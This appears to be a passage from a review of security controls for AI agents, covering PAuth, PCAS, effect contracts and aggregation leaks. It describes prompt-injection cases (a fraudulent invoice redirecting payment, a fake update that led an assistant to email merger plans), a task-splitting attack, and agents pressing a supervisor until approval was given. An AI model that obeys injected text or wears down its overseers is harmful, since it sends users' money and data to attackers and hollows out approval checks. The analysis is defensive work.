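The reply is convincing for actions that the task never needed, but weaker for choices within the task. If hidden text makes the agent report that invoice 4471 is in dispute and leave it unpaid, the agent makes no request that could be refused. Narrow limits also need a trustworthy source. In the altered invoice example, the token named one account, but the criminal had supplied that account. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* avoids this problem by using limits that people had reviewed for each task, rather than inferring them from the user's words.

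Permissions also can't be narrower than the agent's plan requires, and a plan that sends an invoice to an outside service needs more of them than one that reads it locally. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for an adequate plan π that satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is what the user has already granted. If no such plan exists, the agent should ask for a specific extension or propose a more modest result.

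### Deriving the permitted calls from the request

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system that works out the limits on an agent from the user's request. Each service derives which calls it should receive, then checks the values in each call and where they came from. For example, if Alice writes "If invoice 4471 is approved, pay it to the account in our supplier register", the payment service would check that the account number came from the register.

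1. Alice signs the request, and the software around the agent sends it to each service with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The payment service's own language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model has no access to outside data, so the hidden text in the invoice can't reach it.
3. Ordinary code extracts the steps that determine the payment, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice, and turns them into rules. The program itself never runs.
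4. As the agent works, each service returns its data in a signed "envelope", which records a value and how the service produced it.
5. The agent requests the payment and attaches the envelopes. The payment service verifies the signatures, calculates the account and amount it should expect, and compares them with the request.
6. If everything matches, the service pays. Otherwise it asks Alice about this particular payment.

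Alice's slice might look like this:

```
let invoice = archive.get_invoice("4471")
let supplier = register.get_supplier(invoice.supplier_id)
assert invoice.approved
payments.pay(supplier.account, invoice.amount)
```

The account has to come from the supplier register. A request to pay account 9917 would fail the comparison, and Alice would be asked about paying €1,200 to that account. The same method works for values not known in advance. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, a user asks to pay a quarter of a credit card balance. If the card company's envelope contains a balance of $1,200, the bank accepts a payment of $300 but not $301. Rich Authorization Requests can also state an amount, but only once somebody knows it.

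PAuth still depends on the request naming a suitable source. If Alice had written "pay the account on the invoice", and the archive stored that account as a data field, the archive would sign an envelope containing 9917 and the payment would go through. Sharma and colleagues assume that a service reports its own data accurately, and here the archive would accurately report what a fraudulent invoice said. If a language model had to extract the account from the scan instead, PAuth would treat the result as unpredictable and prompt Alice.

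Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, office work, travel and shopping. Most came from AgentDojo, a widely used security test for agents. They replayed a correct run of each task and then made a total of 634 calls that departed from these runs by changing a payee or amount, using a tool the task didn't need, or skipping a condition.

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Departures blocked |
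|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to specify every value | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

GPT-4.1 did the translation in the main runs, and three other models also made no errors on subsets of the tasks. The results were the same on two platforms, one of which ran the tools as separate servers and sent the envelopes over a network. Each service has to pay for its own translation, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task.

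These results are good evidence that the checking works once the rules are right. Ordinary code handles everything after the translation, so a cleverer prompt injection wouldn't change the comparison. The translation had an easier test because most of the tasks were clear and self-contained, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. "Blocked" means that the service asked the user for approval, so a careless approval could still let the payment through.

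### When the request is ambiguous

The 29 original tasks that led to questions were vague or referred to information elsewhere. One asked the agent to "check and update my rent payment for the next month" without giving the new rent. The rewritten version gave the rent as 1,200. Alice's request to "deal with the overdue invoices", which left no amount to sign in a transaction token, would cause the same difficulty.

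Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the request is clear. They suggest that the agent fill in missing values before it submits the task, highlight them, and ask the user to confirm and sign the new text. This gives Alice one request to check instead of a series of prompts. But the agent may already have read the altered invoice. If it fills in account 9917 and Alice signs, PAuth will enforce the criminal's account as part of the task.

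A request can also seem clear but have two meanings. Suppose the cleaning company has sent two invoices and Alice asks the assistant to pay "the cleaning invoice". The agent and the payment service's model might both choose the newer one when she meant the older one. Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will nearly always cause unnecessary questions, because a wrong rule would allow a wrong call only if the two happened to match. That seems right for random errors, but less so when both models are likely to misread the request in the same way.

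Leaving the decision to a model's judgement may be worse than using PAuth, which asks the user when it detects a gap. Tallam cites an evaluation in which the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a false-negative rate of 81 per cent on deliberately ambiguous cases.

PAuth also reduces privacy, because every service that checks a task has to see its text. If a request combined a payment with a medical appointment, the bank would see both. PAuth doesn't prevent an agent from reusing an authorised call in a different session, so the service has to keep sessions separate.

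### Tracking what influenced an action

PAuth starts from one user's task. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, start from an organisation's standing rules, such as "never email confidential data to outsiders". Their system, PCAS, records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the events it influenced. For the altered invoice, part of the graph would be:

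```
invoice → document agent's report → assistant's message → payment request
```

A separate program, the reference monitor, intercepts each action before it happens. It applies the policy to the proposed action and everything that action depends on, however indirectly:

decision = P(action, history)

The policy is written in a form of Datalog, the rule language that Biscuit also uses. Two rules are enough to trace indirect influence:

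```
Depends(later, earlier) :- Edge(earlier, later).
Depends(later, earlier) :- Depends(later, middle), Edge(earlier, middle).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". An event depends on another if an arrow connects them, or if it depends on something the other event influenced. The payment request therefore depends on the invoice, even though the payment agent never opened it.

Palumbo and colleagues tested PCAS policies against one prompt injection. An assistant using GPT-4.1-mini read a file containing a fake system update, with instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a prompt instruction as protection, the assistant sent the plans in all five runs. One PCAS policy let the assistant read everything but blocked email to outsiders once its history included both an untrusted file and sensitive data. That policy stopped the leak in all five runs, as did two based on security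 clearances. The assistant also completed a legitimate task every time. The test covered a single attack on a small model, but the monitor's decision didn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

The most cited result is a rise in policy compliance from 48 to 93 per cent. It comes from six customer service tasks, three for an airline and three for a shop. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every task five times with the policy in the prompt and five times with PCAS enforcing it instead.

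| Tasks | Successful runs with the policy in the prompt | Successful runs with PCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 12 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Shop | 31 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Total | 43 of 90 (48%) | 84 of 90 (93%) |

The largest improvement came when customers wanted to cancel flights for reasons the airline didn't cover. Some relabelled an "accidental booking" as a "change of plans", and others kept asking for an exception. The models handled only 2 of these 30 runs correctly without PCAS, and all 30 with it. On average, runs took about 20 per cent longer with PCAS, mostly because agents retried after a refusal.

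The percentages measure successful runs, not just compliance. With PCAS, no run broke a policy, and the six failures were reasoning errors such as leaving a passenger off a booking. The 48 per cent is a poor estimate of how often agents follow rules in general, because Palumbo and colleagues chose tasks that tend to provoke violations. On one booking task, GPT-5.2 completed two of five runs with PCAS and four of five without it, though this difference could easily be chance.

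The guarantee covers only the written rules and the events the monitor records. Palumbo and colleagues wrote the rules with help from an AI model and checked them by hand. Agents that can run any code may pass information through files or network connections that never appear in the graph. Agents can also get approval without much scrutiny. In a test on drug safety, agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a database. The supervisor always refused the first request, and PCAS sent the agents instructions to keep asking until they got approval.

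A history of influence may also be too coarse for Alice's company, because PCAS usually treats an action as dependent on the agent's whole conversation so far. A rule against payments influenced by outside documents would block every invoice payment, since each one starts with an invoice from outside the company. The company needs a rule about the account number itself, such as requiring it to match the supplier register. Zhou and Zhang describe systems such as CaMeL, which track individual values through a computation and could apply such a rule more precisely. These systems also need explicit rules for when less trusted data may influence a protected decision.

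### When a permitted summary reveals too much

Tracking sources also matters when nobody has hidden any instructions. Suppose Ben may not see individual salaries, but may read these documents for budgeting:

| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
| March payroll summary | 5 people, €21,000 in total |
| April payroll summary | 6 people, €25,200 in total |
| Staff list | Dana joined on 1 April, and nobody left |

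He asks an agent why payroll costs went up. The agent reads all three documents, each with permission, and answers that Dana joined on a salary of €4,200. If nobody else's pay changed, that is correct:

€25,200 − €21,000 = €4,200

Tallam writes the general problem as f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ) → r, where the d's are documents the user may read, f is whatever the agent does with them, and r is the result. The access system determines whether the user may read each document, but not whether they may read r. The problem is older than AI, and people who protect statistical databases and classified files have long dealt with it. In an agent system, however, f is a neural network that nobody has formally specified, and the agent may choose the documents as it works. Whoever reads r may not know which ones it used.

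No check on the answer can fully establish whether it discloses private information, because what it reveals also depends on what the reader already knows. If the agent had reported only that April's payroll was €4,200 higher, the answer would have contained no name or salary. But if Ben had met Dana on her first day that month, he could guess that the increase was her salary.

Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into harmless-looking subtasks which together break a security policy. The attack had a 71 per cent success rate across 14 business scenarios. Tallam presents this as direct evidence that combined results are a practical danger, which is only partly right because combining identifying details is one of the attack's four methods. The others include secretly sending data out and widening the scope of a request. Tallam also cites a closer example, a study in which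 agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to particular people.

A company can limit known combinations, for example by stopping an agent from using two payroll summaries and the staff list in one answer for anyone who lacks access to salaries. PCAS can express such a rule, since its email policy blocks one combination of untrusted and sensitive data. But somebody has to think of each combination first. A collection of 200 documents contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, so the company would have to write rules for categories of documents instead. Broad categories would block useful work, such as Ben's comparison of two months' costs. And if the rule covers only one session, Ben can get around it by asking for the March total on Monday and the April total on Tuesday.

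If Dana complains after the answer has gone out, the company can use a record of sources to find out which documents the agent used and add a rule for that combination. But the record won't include a subtraction that Ben did himself.

### What systems enforce and what they only record

The 2026 reviews describe many working controls, but most cover one part of the problem. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found the main gaps in enforcement while the agent is running and in limits on combined information. They found few documented deployments that reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

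Zhou and Zhang's comparison of mechanisms, together with the systems above, suggests this division:

| Property | What current systems do | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The right program is calling | Enforce it | Attackers not controlling the program or its key |
| A delegate has no more authority than its delegator | Enforce it with tokens that agents can only narrow | The service evaluating every limit |
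| A call uses a permitted tool and permitted values | Enforce it where a monitor covers every call | An accurate description of what the tool does |
| Untrusted data doesn't control a sensitive action | Enforce it in some research systems | Correct labels, and no routes around the monitor |
| Combined data reveals nothing forbidden | Enforce it for combinations that someone has listed, and at best record the rest | Complete records of sources |
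| Each earlier agent handled the task correctly | Mostly record who took part | Logs from every service |
| The action is what the user really wanted | Record the request and the action for a person to compare | Somebody reading the record |

An enforced limit can also lose its meaning on the way to the service. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to one person, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service validates it without error and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this is, in simplified form:

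effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the approved policy permits

A company needs to know what each of an agent's tools can do. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list the data a tool may read, where it may send that data and what it may change. If a text-recognition tool starts forwarding scans to another company and nobody updates its contract, a check that relies on the contract will miss the disclosure.

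Ibrahim and Li consider it impractical to prevent all misuse, so they want systems to keep faithful records for detecting and investigating it. That is sensible for combinations nobody foresaw. But after a payment, the record may only help the company ask for its money back, so it is worth enforcing where the account number comes from before the money leaves.

Zhou and Zhang also want tests to cover which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what the agent did. If the payment agent ignores the hidden text and pays the right account, the test shows that the model chose well that time. The company should then use the same agent's credentials to send the payment service a request to pay account 9917, to see whether anything besides the model would have stopped the payment.
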